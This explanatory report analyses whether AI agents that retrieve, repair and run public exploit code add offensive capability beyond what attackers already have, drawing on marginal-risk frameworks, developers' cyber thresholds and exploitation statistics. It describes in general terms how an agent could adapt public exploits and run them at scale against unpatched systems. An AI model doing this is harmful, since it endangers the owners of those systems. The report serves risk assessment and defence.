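# Whether AI agents add offensive capability when exploit code is already public

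## What is being compared

Attackers can break into a computer by exploiting a flaw in its software. People who find such flaws often publish code that demonstrates them, and anyone can download it. Security staff use this code to test their own systems, and criminals use it to attack other people's. AI systems that can operate a computer can now fetch, repair and run the code. It is easy to make the wrong comparison when judging how much this helps an attacker. The right one is between what an attacker can do with the code and an AI, and what the same attacker could already do with the code alone.

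### A flaw in a library catalogue

Shelfwren is an invented program that public libraries use to run their online catalogues. Version 4.2 has a vulnerability: a search typed in an odd form returns the names of borrowers instead of a list of books. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page from the CERT Coordination Center, which helps software makers and people who find security flaws deal with those flaws, defines the term as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The search violates an implicit policy, since no library ever wrote down that its search box must not reveal who borrowed what. Vulnerabilities can come from programming mistakes, careless settings, or unexpected interactions between systems.

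The flaw is a zero-day as long as Shelfwren's maker doesn't know about it. Then a librarian stumbles on the odd search and reports it. The maker writes a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw, and ships it as version 4.3. The flaw also gets a public identifier, called a CVE ID (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Each ID refers to one specific vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. The catalogue exists so that professionals can be sure they are discussing the same issue, according to OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*. Exploit collections also label attack code with these IDs, which makes it easier to find the code for a particular flaw.

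Once the flaw is public, it is called an n-day, or a "one-day" in some papers. Some libraries install 4.3 the same week. Others have nobody to install it and run 4.2 for another year, and the n-day works against them as well as the zero-day did. Public exploit code matters mostly in this period, when the patch is out but not everyone has installed it. Many attacks come earlier. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimated the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, which means that attackers routinely use a flaw before its patch is out. Usually no public exploit code exists at that stage, so what an agent adds there is a separate question from the one in this report.

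An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to make a system do something its owner did not permit. Suppose the librarian publishes twenty lines of code that send the odd search to a test copy of Shelfwren 4.2 and print one made-up borrower's record. This proof of concept (PoC) shows that the flaw is real, but it may fail on a real library's system. Some months later, a professional rewrites it to detect which version is running, handle unusual settings and avoid crashing the catalogue. It is now a weaponised exploit, meaning that it is reliable and well packaged enough to work against real targets.

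An agent might help mostly by closing the gap between those two programs. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard way to grade the severity of flaws, used to have a scale for that gap. In the older wording, which CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* preserves, a proof of concept "may require substantial modification by a skilled attacker", functional code works in most situations where the vulnerability exists, and at the top grade attackers have reliable automated tools that are easy to use. The current version has fewer grades. A flaw is graded "Proof-of-Concept" when proof-of-concept code is public and nobody knows of attacks or of kits that simplify them, and "Attacked" once either is known. Defenders can learn more from the current grades about what attackers are doing, but less about how much work the code still needs.

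"Weaponised" also has more than one meaning. *Exploit Intelligence 101*, a glossary from the exploit-tracking company VulnCheck, uses the word for point-and-click exploits that work on all or most targets, and also for any exploit that attackers have reportedly used in the wild, however crude. This report uses it only in the first sense.

### Three places to find exploit code

Exploit-DB is an archive of exploits that OffSec maintains as a non-profit public service. OffSec trains and certifies penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report how they did it. It opened the archive in November 2009, when it rebuilt the database of an older site called milw0rm and began to take submissions (*Offensive Security Exploit Archive Online*, 2009). According to OffSec's *About The Exploit Database*, the archive gathers exploits and proofs of concept from direct submissions,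 mailing lists and other public sources, and also holds copies of the vulnerable software. Anyone can therefore try the code on a private copy, as a tester might before working on a client's machine.

Metasploit is a working tool that the security company Rapid7 has developed jointly with volunteers since 2009, according to Rapid7's *Open Source Communities*. It consists of modules, and an exploit module uses a vulnerability and delivers a payload, the code that then runs on the target. Rapid7's *Metasploit 2025 Annual Wrap-Up* counted 139 new modules and 66 contributors that year. Unlike most public exploit code, a module goes through review. Rapid7 (2012) described how its researchers work with each contributor to bring the code up to standard, check that it does what it should without destabilising the target, and then rank it by reliability. Even reviewed code can leave its user with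 work to do, as the ranks in Rapid7's *The Modules Page* show. The best modules never crash the service they attack. A middling one is reliable but depends on a specific version that it cannot dependably detect, and some near the bottom work less than half the time on common platforms.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a site where programmers store and share all kinds of code, and exploits are a small part of it. Users don't have to show that an exploit works before posting it. GitHub recommends, but does not require, that people who post potentially harmful research include a warning and a contact address. Its policy allows "dual-use" material, which can serve both attack and defence, because it considers publication educational and, on balance, good for the security community. The policy bars people from using the site directly in unlawful attacks. If abuse of an exploit is very widespread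 and attackers are distributing it through GitHub in an ongoing attack, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually by requiring a login.

That policy came out of a dispute that began in March 2021, when GitHub removed a proof of concept for ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server that attackers were already exploiting widely. The security company Tenable objected in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal kept researchers from analysing the exploit and learning how to detect and block it, while the attacks continued anyway. GitHub consulted its users and rewrote the rules, and SecurityWeek reported that the new version explicitly permits exploit research.

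Defenders also have a more routine use for public code, which is to help decide what to fix first when an organisation has thousands of unpatched flaws. CERT/CC's *Gathering Information About Exploitation* sets out one scheme that sorts flaws into three groups: those attackers are using, those with a public proof of concept in places like Metasploit or Exploit-DB, and those with neither.

Still, not all defenders want everything published at once. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* treats harm reduction as a balance between letting defenders act and avoiding an increase in attackers' advantage. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* notes that when a finder and a software maker agree on a joint announcement, they typically leave out the proof of concept to slow down anyone trying to build an attack. Withholding it makes sense only if a published exploit saves attackers real work. Tenable's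 complaint is consistent with this, since it concerns a moment when the attackers already had what they needed.

### From a public file to a successful attack

Suppose someone with bad intentions downloads the Shelfwren code. Quite a lot still stands between that person and a library's records.

The attacker needs a library that still runs version 4.2 on a machine reachable from the internet. Finding one takes skill at surveying networks and interpreting ambiguous evidence. VulnCheck uses a separate term, "potentially vulnerable servers", for machines that show signs of a known flaw but may turn out not to have it when someone interacts with them directly.

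The attacker next has to choose which code to use. Several files may carry the same CVE ID but differ in programming language and in how much repair they need. Choosing one requires reading them and knowing the flaw well enough to tell which file actually targets it. Judging whether the chosen file works is a separate skill, closer to a software tester's. When an exploit fails on a test copy, somebody has to work out whether the fault is in the code, the copy or the attacker's setup.

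The code then has to fit the target. An exploit written for a default installation in English may fail on an older release in another language with many settings changed. Adapting it requires programming and an understanding of why the exploit works. Rapid7 conceded that even its own test lab cannot reproduce every system. Low-skilled attackers, known in the trade as "script kiddies", typically get stuck at this step because they can run tools made by others but cannot write or repair an exploit.

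The attacker may want something other than a list of borrowers, such as the library's payroll. Reaching it means combining the Shelfwren flaw with other steps, perhaps in an exploit chain, where two or more vulnerabilities together give more access than each would alone. That takes planning and an understanding of how the parts of a network trust one another. Running the attack on a live system takes an operator's judgement, because a crash or a burst of strange traffic may alert the owner. Keeping access afterwards takes a system administrator's knowledge, since restarts and clean-ups can shut an intruder out. Public code also helps with keeping access. Rapid7 reports that more than 30 Metasploit modules for this purpose were reorganised in 2025, so even an attacker without an AI agent has public tools for more than getting in.

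Security researchers usually divide an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to carrying out the attacker's final goal. The Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses these stages to look for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort and knowledge. It argues that the main danger from AI is a sharp drop in the time, effort and knowledge those stages require. It also observes that tests of AI models concentrate on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglect reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access.

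The same agent may help one attacker much more than another, depending on which step each finds hardest. Suppose an attack has seven independent steps, all of which must succeed. With invented numbers, an attacker who succeeds at adaptation 20% of the time and at each of the other six steps 95% of the time completes the whole attack about 15% of the time. An agent that raises only the adaptation rate, to 80%, brings the total to about 59%. An agent that instead raises the other six rates to 100% brings it to 20%.

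### Agents, retrieval and the baseline

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that repeatedly runs tools, reads their results and chooses its next step. In principle it can attempt everything described above: read the exploit, try it, read the error, change a line and try again. An agentic offensive framework is software that connects a model to security-testing tools so that the model can attack a system with little human direction.

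Retrieval means that the model fetches outside text or code, by web search or from a database, while it works on a task. *Exploit Availability Check*, an add-on for Anthropic's agent Claude Code that kevinmhorvath published in August 2026, uses retrieval for defense. Given a CVE ID, it searches Metasploit, Exploit-DB, trackers of GitHub code and other sources, and reports how mature the available exploits are, so that the user knows what to patch first. An attacker's agent could do the same lookup and then try to use the exploits it finds.

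The baseline is what the same attacker could do in the same time with existing tools and information but without the AI system. Counterfactual uplift is the difference between what the attacker achieves with the AI system and this baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments that give AI to some participants and not to others, warns that researchers use "baseline" both for a measurement of the same people before they get the AI and for a separate group that never gets it. Only a comparison with the separate group, with participants randomly assigned, shows what the AI caused, because people improve with practice anyway. The paper also cautions that the word "uplift" suggests the effect must be an improvement. As used here, counterfactual uplift can be zero or negative, for example when an agent wastes its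 user's time on an approach that fails.

The baseline depends partly on policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which sets its cyberattack threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" for a moderately skilled attacker. Under that wording, the baseline includes Exploit-DB and Metasploit, and supplying a file the attacker could have downloaded does not count as uplift. However, the threshold concerns discovering new vulnerabilities and automating attacks on them, so an agent that only made old exploits far easier to use might never cross it.

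Studies with human participants tend to use a similar baseline. In research on chemical and biological risk, control groups usually have basic internet access but no AI, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests. This separation is getting harder to maintain because search engines now include AI in their results and participants can ask a chatbot at home. When the control group uses AI in these ways, it performs better than it should, and the study understates how useful the AI is.

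### Four success rates

Two things can now vary independently. The attacker has an agent or does not, and public exploit code is available or is not. For a given attacker, target, time limit and definition of success, this gives four success rates:

| | Without public code | With public code |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | p00 | p01 |
| Agent | p10 | p11 |

When the code is public, the agent's uplift is p11 − p01. Both terms include the code, so the code's own effect is not counted as uplift from the agent. When the attacker has an agent, retrieval adds p11 − p10.

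Here are two examples. All the numbers are invented.

| | p00 | p01 | p10 | p11 | Agent adds | Retrieval adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 2% | 20% | 15% | 60% | 40 points | 45 points |
| Example B | 2% | 20% | 55% | 60% | 40 points | 5 points |

In example A, the agent is poor at writing exploits from scratch but good at fixing ones it finds. Without the public code, its success rate falls from 60% to 15%. In example B, a better model can build most of what it needs, so retrieval hardly matters. A researcher who switched retrieval on and off would report a large effect in A and a small one in B, and might conclude from B that combining public code with agents is not worrying. Yet in both examples the agent raises the user's success rate from 20% to 60%. Whether retrieval helps the agent is a separate question from whether the agent helps the user.

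Another comparison is whether public code helps an agent more than it helps a person, measured as (p11 − p10) − (p01 − p00). In example A this is 45 − 18 = 27 points, so the code helps the agent more. In example B it is 5 − 18 = −13 points, because the agent already has most of what the code would supply. In A, taking exploits offline would therefore badly hurt attackers who use agents, while in B it would mainly hurt attackers who do not, along with defenders.

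Experiments rarely measure all four rates. A benchmark that tests an agent on a list of flaws, with and without web access, measures p10 and p11, but it includes no humans, so there is no p01 to subtract. A trial that lets all participants search the web and gives half of them an agent measures p01 and p11, but does not show what the agent could do without web access.

Another problem with p10 is that models train on enormous quantities of public text and code, so an agent with no web access may still reproduce an exploit that was in its training data. An experiment that turns retrieval off therefore measures only how much the agent gains from being able to fetch the code during the test, which may be much less than it gains from the code ever having been public.

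All four rates also describe one attempt by one kind of attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues separate "capability uplift", where AI improves people's skills and lets more of them mount sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", where attacks become faster and more numerous. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) likewise calculates changes in the number of attackers and attempts separately from changes in how often attempts succeed. An agent could leave p11 equal to p01 and still increase harm by letting one person make a hundred attempts in the time one attempt used to take.

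Examples A and B set p01 at 20%, which assumes that a person with public code and no agent usually fails. Published exploits might instead be so good and so easy to run that p01 is 58%. If p10 is 15% and p11 is 60%, as in example A, retrieval still adds 45 percentage points, but the agent adds only 2. People who doubt that AI adds much marginal risk (the expected harm beyond what existing technology already makes possible) are in effect assuming that p01 is high.

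## The argument that public code leaves little risk to add

In early 2024, AI researchers disagreed about whether companies should let anyone download their models. One worry was that the models would help hackers, fraudsters and people trying to make biological weapons. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, pointed out that some of this help was already available through a web search. They proposed judging the models by their marginal risk and set out six steps for doing so. They wrote the steps for downloadable models but allowed for other comparisons, so the steps also work for comparing an agent that retrieves public exploits with the baseline.

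### Six steps for judging added risk

The analysis starts by naming the threat, including the attackers and their resources. For cybersecurity, Kapoor and colleagues chose automated vulnerability detection, in which anyone from a lone hacker to a state uses software to find new flaws. They complained that researchers often lump different cyber threats together, and said that creating malware, for example, needs its own analysis. Retrieving public exploits also needs its own analysis, because the flaw is already known and the threat is that someone fetches the code, gets it working and runs it against systems whose owners haven't installed the patch. A low-skilled attacker and a state agency also need separate analyses, because the agency employs people who can write exploits.

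The next step is to assess the risk and the defences that exist without the AI. Attackers looking for new flaws already had an advantage, since they need only one that works while defenders have to deal with all of them. They also had Metasploit and "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks. With public exploits, the attacker doesn't need to find a flaw. As defences, Kapoor and colleagues listed layered security, scanning one's own software, and "bug bounties" (payments to people who report flaws). A bounty doesn't help much against an exploit already on GitHub. The main defence against such an exploit is the patch, which usually exists already, though somebody has to install it.

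The fourth step is to look for evidence that AI adds to the risk. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with a downloadable model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools that supposedly did this, but it was unclear whether they used such models. For public exploits, a report that somebody broke into a company with an agent and a Metasploit module doesn't prove that the agent added to the risk, because the module alone might have been enough.

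Kapoor and colleagues then considered how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, and they expected AI to help. Researchers had used language models to extend the coverage of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, and Google was using models to explain what malicious files do. They thought fast automated analysis would favour defenders because defenders have better access to their own systems.

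The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions, and theirs were substantial. They rated the marginal risk of downloadable models for vulnerability detection as low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues called this analysis preliminary. They checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and judged six of the studies incomplete. They said the gaps left those studies insufficient to show that the models increased risk, but didn't make them wrong. By the same reasoning, a lack of proof that agents add much risk doesn't show that they add little.

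In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues examined over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 new challenges, of which it solved 12. They concluded that the AI of the time gave attackers more speed and scale but did not bring disruptive change. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It is now much harder to assume that better models will not change the balance between attackers and defenders. An attacker with such a model has less need for other people's exploits, but the model may still help a lot when an exploit is public, because the skills needed to write an exploit are also useful for fixing a broken one.

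### The argument, premise by premise

Kapoor and colleagues did not discuss agents that retrieve exploits. But someone who doubts that such agents matter could build on their framework as follows:

1. Exploit code is public for many of the flaws that remain on unpatched systems.
2. Attackers who want the code can find it without an agent.
3. The agent supplies nothing else that matters. Whatever other work an attack takes, either the attacker can already do it or the agent can't.
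4. So an attacker with an agent achieves little more than the same attacker without one.

Phishing offers a precedent. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) found no wave of phishing after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, even though language models write fluent emails. The FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, and another group that counts attacks saw a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishers, though they allow that criminals may just have been slow to adopt the models. If getting hold of code isn't what limits hackers either, an agent that fetches it will make just as little difference.

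Premise 1 is true, but it covers only flaws with public exploit code. The argument therefore doesn't apply to zero-days or to patched flaws for which nobody has published code yet. Public exploit code also varies greatly in quality.

Premise 2 is also mostly true, since anyone can search the repositories by CVE ID. An agent may save some time choosing between several files for the same flaw, but a person who can't find the code at all is probably not much of a threat.

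Premise 3 is the doubtful one. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an analysis by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which found that AI costs about one-thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks that both can do. For example, AI fixed a fault in database software for under $2 of computing, a task that takes a skilled person over two hours. Repairing an exploit is similar work, so the saving matters even to attackers who could do it themselves.

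Suppose, using invented numbers, that fitting a public exploit to one library's system takes $60 of skilled labour and that an attempt brings in $20 on average. The attacker would lose $40 per attempt, so doesn't try. If the labour cost one-thirtieth as much, or $2, each attempt would make an average profit of $18. The code was already public and each attempt would be as likely to succeed as before, but attacking every library that runs the program would now be profitable.

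A defender of the argument could reply that many attacks don't need to be adapted to their targets. If a module already works on most targets, an agent would save hardly any labour, and a simple script can run the module against thousands of machines. This is a good reply for the best modules. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much work remains after someone downloads the code, and how much of that work an agent can do.

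### Three meanings of "available"

People who say that exploit code is "available" may mean that it exists in public, that an attacker can find it, or that this particular attacker can use it. Suppose the librarian's code for Shelfwren sits on GitHub under an uninformative name. Hardly anyone will find it until someone adds the CVE ID, and then anybody can. A teenager downloads it, tries it on a library with unusual settings, gets an error and gives up. A professional tester gets the same error but has the code working within the hour.

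The argument holds only if the code is usable. The code exists (premise 1) and attackers can find it (premise 2), but neither premise implies that an attacker working alone would succeed with it. The teenager's baseline success rate is close to zero even though the exploit is on a public website. Usability also depends on the target and on time. If the teenager would need a month to fix the code and the library patches next week, the code isn't usable for this attack.

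Kapoor and colleagues come close to this distinction when they note that, for biological weapons, access to information may not be a major barrier and the real obstacles may come later. This is a reason to worry less about a chatbot that only repeats public information and more about an agent that runs code, reads the error and tries again, because such an agent is meant to help with the later obstacles.

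The argument is strongest for weaponised exploits, because almost anyone who finds the code can use it. Someone who finds a rough proof of concept may still be far from able to use it.

### How AI developers treat existing tools

AI developers have to decide what counts as existing capability when they choose which models need extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for these companies, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member has published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that setting thresholds for them can be hard.

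OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for deciding which dangerous capabilities to track most closely. One is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that it could not currently be caused with existing tools and without advanced AI "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". If a wave of break-ins used to take a state's resources and an agent lets one person carry it out, the harm is net new even if every exploit involved is ten years old. A separate criterion requires the harm to be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most attacks with public code fall far below that threshold.

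OpenAI gives tools available in 2021 as an example of the baseline. A fixed date keeps last year's AI models from gradually becoming part of the baseline, but it is awkward for exploits. Nobody in 2021 had an exploit for a flaw that researchers discovered in 2025, so on a literal reading, an agent that merely downloaded one would be providing something new.

OpenAI uses the "net new" criterion only to choose which fields to track, and uses separate thresholds to determine when a model needs safeguards. A model counts as "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Unlike the threshold for biological weapons, this one is not explicitly defined relative to the tools of 2021. An agent that repaired public exploits and ran them in large numbers could plausibly qualify.

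In a later post, OpenAI defined "High" more narrowly, as developing working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully helping with complex, stealthy intrusions. An agent that only made old exploits easier to use against neglected systems would not meet that definition. The top threshold, "Critical", covers zero-days and novel attack strategies, so public code is barely relevant to it.

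These rules date from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the framework would change, but OpenAI's September announcement that Astra had reached "Critical" still referred to the April 2025 update. The threshold that matters most for public exploits is "High", which earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, had already reached, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

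OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. The lowest of the framework's three cyber tiers covers help equivalent to publicly available resources, such as requests for publicly documented exploit information. The second tier starts where a model gives small organisations substantial uplift by removing bottlenecks to scaling their operations. Fetching an exploit would belong in the lowest tier, while fetching, repairing and running exploits against thousands of systems would be closer to the second. But the lowest tier also includes "material technical assistance" to active operations that use known methods. That can be far more than a search engine offers, so a model could stay in the lowest tier and still give some attackers a lot of uplift.

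Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold in its table of dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The policy uses the phrase "marginal risk analysis" for an argument that Anthropic's systems pose relatively little risk given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. OpenAI uses "marginal risk" in much the same way when discussing whether it may adjust its safeguards after a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

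Both companies compare their AI with other AI, whereas Kapoor and colleagues also compare AI with older technology. If two companies offer equally good hacking agents, each can truthfully say that its own adds little to what the other provides, even if either agent adds a great deal to what attackers can do with Exploit-DB alone. Anthropic does commit to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, however small its own contribution.

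Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from what attacks have traditionally cost human attackers, including how hard it is to carry out more of them. They compare their method to measuring inflation, with researchers keeping a "basket" of typical attacks and tracking how AI changes the cost of each stage. A public exploit has already lowered some of those costs, so an agent that only fetched it would save the attacker little. The method would record a further drop if an agent repaired the exploit at low cost. This is a research method and sets no threshold for the company's models, but it accounts for existing tools more precisely than the thresholds above do.

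### Whether attackers would use it

Developers judge whether a model has crossed a threshold largely by testing what it can do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco argue that these tests alone misstate the risk, which also depends on whether attackers would adopt the capability and how much harm would follow. They expect attackers to adopt AI that cuts costs, lets them hit more targets, requires little skill or helps them evade defences. The harm then depends on who the attackers are, whether the AI makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who couldn't attack before.

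They cite as a warning the research on "adversarial examples", pictures altered so that image-recognition software misreads them. The best-known early paper has over 18,000 citations, but they found a striking absence of documented cases of criminals doing harm with the sophisticated methods that researchers study. People who want to fool a camera tend to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

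Lukošiūtė and Swanda also ran their own test. They wrote 100 realistic technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot, without stating any malicious purpose, and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the requests and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate. The chatbots sped up known techniques somewhat, but they did not greatly reduce costs or allow attacks on many more targets, and complete novices still couldn't carry out an attack from start to finish.

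That rating doesn't apply to agents with public exploits. None of the 100 questions concerned initial access, the stage at which an attacker first breaks into a system, often with such an exploit. The models are also about two years old. An agent also differs from a chatbot on the factors that Lukošiūtė and Swanda list. It may cut labour costs sharply and work on many targets at once. It doesn't make a new kind of attack possible, since the exploits are old, but it may bring in new attackers if it is easy enough to use. In 2025 most agents still required custom software and a lot of skill to build, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected that attackers might adopt them more widely once that changed.

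They discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will take up. A capability that looks useless today may become practical after a small change in technology, so it is safer to test for everything and treat the results as an early warning. They concede that their list of factors is probably incomplete, but reply that researchers can't study everything and need some way to choose.

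Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend measuring how well attackers do without AI and with the tools they already have. This would be a modest addition to the usual tests, and it would help considerably with public exploits. Without it, an agent's high score could mean that the agent is good or that the exploits were easy.

### Defenders can look things up too

The owner of a system can use the same agent as the attacker. The agent can find which public exploits affect the owner's software, try them on a test copy, and check that the patch stops them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, describes the present as a "defender's window", a period in which AI can give defenders a meaningful but perhaps temporary advantage. If defenders gain as much as attackers, an agent could help attackers a great deal without increasing overall harm.

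But many organisations patch slowly for reasons that looking up an exploit doesn't fix. OpenAI's proposals list underfunded maintenance among problems that have persisted for decades. An agent that finds a zero-day gives the software's maker new information, but when it retrieves an exploit for an n-day, the patch is already out and the organisation lacks someone to install it, check that the catalogue still works and deal with complaints if it doesn't. An agent might do some of this work too, but libraries with nobody to install patches probably have nobody to set up an agent either. Kapoor and colleagues made their low rating conditional on defenders investing in the new tools, and these libraries are among the least likely to do so.

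Libraries that patch, but slowly, lose the most when agents speed up exploitation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers need 30 days after a patch comes out to get an exploit working on typical systems, and that agents cut this to 2 days. A library that patches after 60 days would be open to attack for 58 days instead of 30, and one that patches after 20 days would be open for 18 days instead of none. A library that never patches would be open to attack either way, though it might get more attempts.

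## What exploit repositories contain and how attackers have used them

Attackers had free exploit code long before they had AI agents. Researchers have counted how much of this code is published and how many flaws attackers exploit. These counts are the best guide to the baseline without AI agents, although they measure flaws much better than they measure attacks.

### How much code there is, and how soon it appears

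Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, checked 75,807 vulnerabilities against two common repositories of public exploits. Over six years, 3,164 of the vulnerabilities got public code, and about 4.1% got it within a year. Among those that got code, the median wait was two days, though late exploits raised the mean to 91. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also finds that most exploits come out within a week of the patch. For vulnerabilities where code appears this quickly, an agent can't save an attacker much waiting time, so any savings have to come after the attacker has downloaded the code.

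The newest count is far higher. Condon, Baines and Black (2026), in *The 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report*, found that 10,480 of the 40,085 vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE IDs, or 26%, had proof-of-concept code or exploit details by the end of that year. Publication hasn't necessarily risen sixfold since 2020, because VulnCheck draws on more than 500 sources, including GitHub, and counts written details as well as code. Some of the growth is real, since the number of flaws that got exploit code in the year of their CVE ID rose 16.5% in 2025. Condon and colleagues attribute much of that rise to low-quality code written with AI.

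Public exploits are also spread very unevenly across flaws. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for those 10,480 flaws, an average of fewer than two each. But React2Shell, a flaw in widely used software for building websites, collected 236 valid public exploits in the last four weeks of 2025, more than any other vulnerability in history.

Only a small share of this is code that almost anyone can run. Metasploit added 139 modules in 2025, about one for every hundred exploits that VulnCheck tracked, so most flaws with public code don't have a module. But Metasploit's contributors presumably prefer flaws that are useful for breaking in, so the average module matters more than the average public exploit.

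### How few flaws attackers use

VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited 422 of 2025's CVEs, about 1%, by the end of that year. Even if all 422 had public code, they would make up only 4% of the flaws with public code. Attackers also exploit flaws without public code. In January 2026, there was still no public or commercial exploit for a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware gangs (criminals who lock up a victim's data and demand payment) are known to have used.

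Since then, the number of recorded flaws has risen sharply. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another tally showed 97,664 on 14 November, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. VulnCheck says the share of flaws that are exploited has nevertheless held steady at about 1.4%.

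Garrity (2026) explains in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* how VulnCheck calculates that percentage. The company counts the flaws of any age that it newly learned attackers were exploiting, 495 in the first half of 2026, and divides by the number of CVEs published in the same period. The result is therefore not the share of 2026's flaws that attackers have exploited. The ratio was 2.7% in late 2023. It fell in the first half of 2026 because the number of published CVEs grew by 45% from the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws grew by 10%. Registering thousands of obscure flaws would also lower the ratio without making any computer safer. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE IDs, which inflates only the count of published flaws.

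Other counts give similarly low shares. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) analysed 473 exploited vulnerabilities, a number that Duo, another security company, compared with more than 17,000 CVEs from 2019. Root Evidence (2026), a startup that sells help deciding which flaws to fix, also found a low share across eight and a half years of CVEs. It has a commercial interest in a low figure. It also took its exploitation data from VulnCheck and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, so it doesn't independently confirm VulnCheck's numbers.

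| Source | Flaws covered | Exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Kenna Security | CVEs from 2019 | 473 of over 17,000 (under 2.8%) |
| Root Evidence | CVEs from January 2018 to July 2026 | 3,769 of 253,912 (1.48%) |
| Condon and colleagues | CVEs with 2025 IDs, by the end of 2025 | 422 of 40,085 (1%) |
| Garrity | Newly exploited flaws of any age per CVE published, first half of 2026 | 1.4% |

The number of exploited flaws can grow even when their share of all published flaws holds steady or falls. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Cisco Talos researchers found a 105% rise in published CVEs in a year and a 37% rise in additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double* (Greig, 2026). Garrity,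 however, counted roughly 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with 2024 and 2025. But the median time from a CVE's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

Public code can help with most of this exploitation. In Root Evidence's data, 81% of exploited flaws already had a patch when exploitation was first confirmed. This can be consistent with Google Cloud's estimate that exploitation comes on average seven days before the patch, because a minority of zero-days that attackers used long before a patch could pull the average to before the patch date. Old flaws also stay useful to attackers, as 30% of the patched flaws they took up in 2026 had been patched for more than a year.

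All these figures count flaws, so a flaw that a single gang used once counts the same as one that a network of hijacked machines used against a large share of the internet. If agents made existing exploits easier to run, the likely result would be more attempts and more victims per flaw, and the 1.4% might not change at all. A flat rate is therefore decent evidence that attackers haven't rushed to take up thousands of new flaws, but it doesn't show much about whether agents help them with the flaws they already use.

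The counts also don't show why attackers ignore around 10,000 flaws from 2025 that have public code. Some may affect software that hardly anyone runs, or give an intruder nothing worth having, and agents would change little in those cases. Others may be like the library program from the previous section, where adapting the exploit to each target costs more than the break-in earns. Agents could make those flaws worth exploiting. The totals don't show how many flaws belong in each group.

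### Whether publishing code leads to attacks

If releasing exploit code led to more attacks before agents existed, then making a flaw easier to exploit has mattered in the past, and an agent that makes it easier still might matter too. It is hard to tell whether the releases caused attacks, because researchers and criminals are interested in the same flaws. A flaw in a popular mail server will attract both exploit code and attacks, even if no attacker ever downloads the code.

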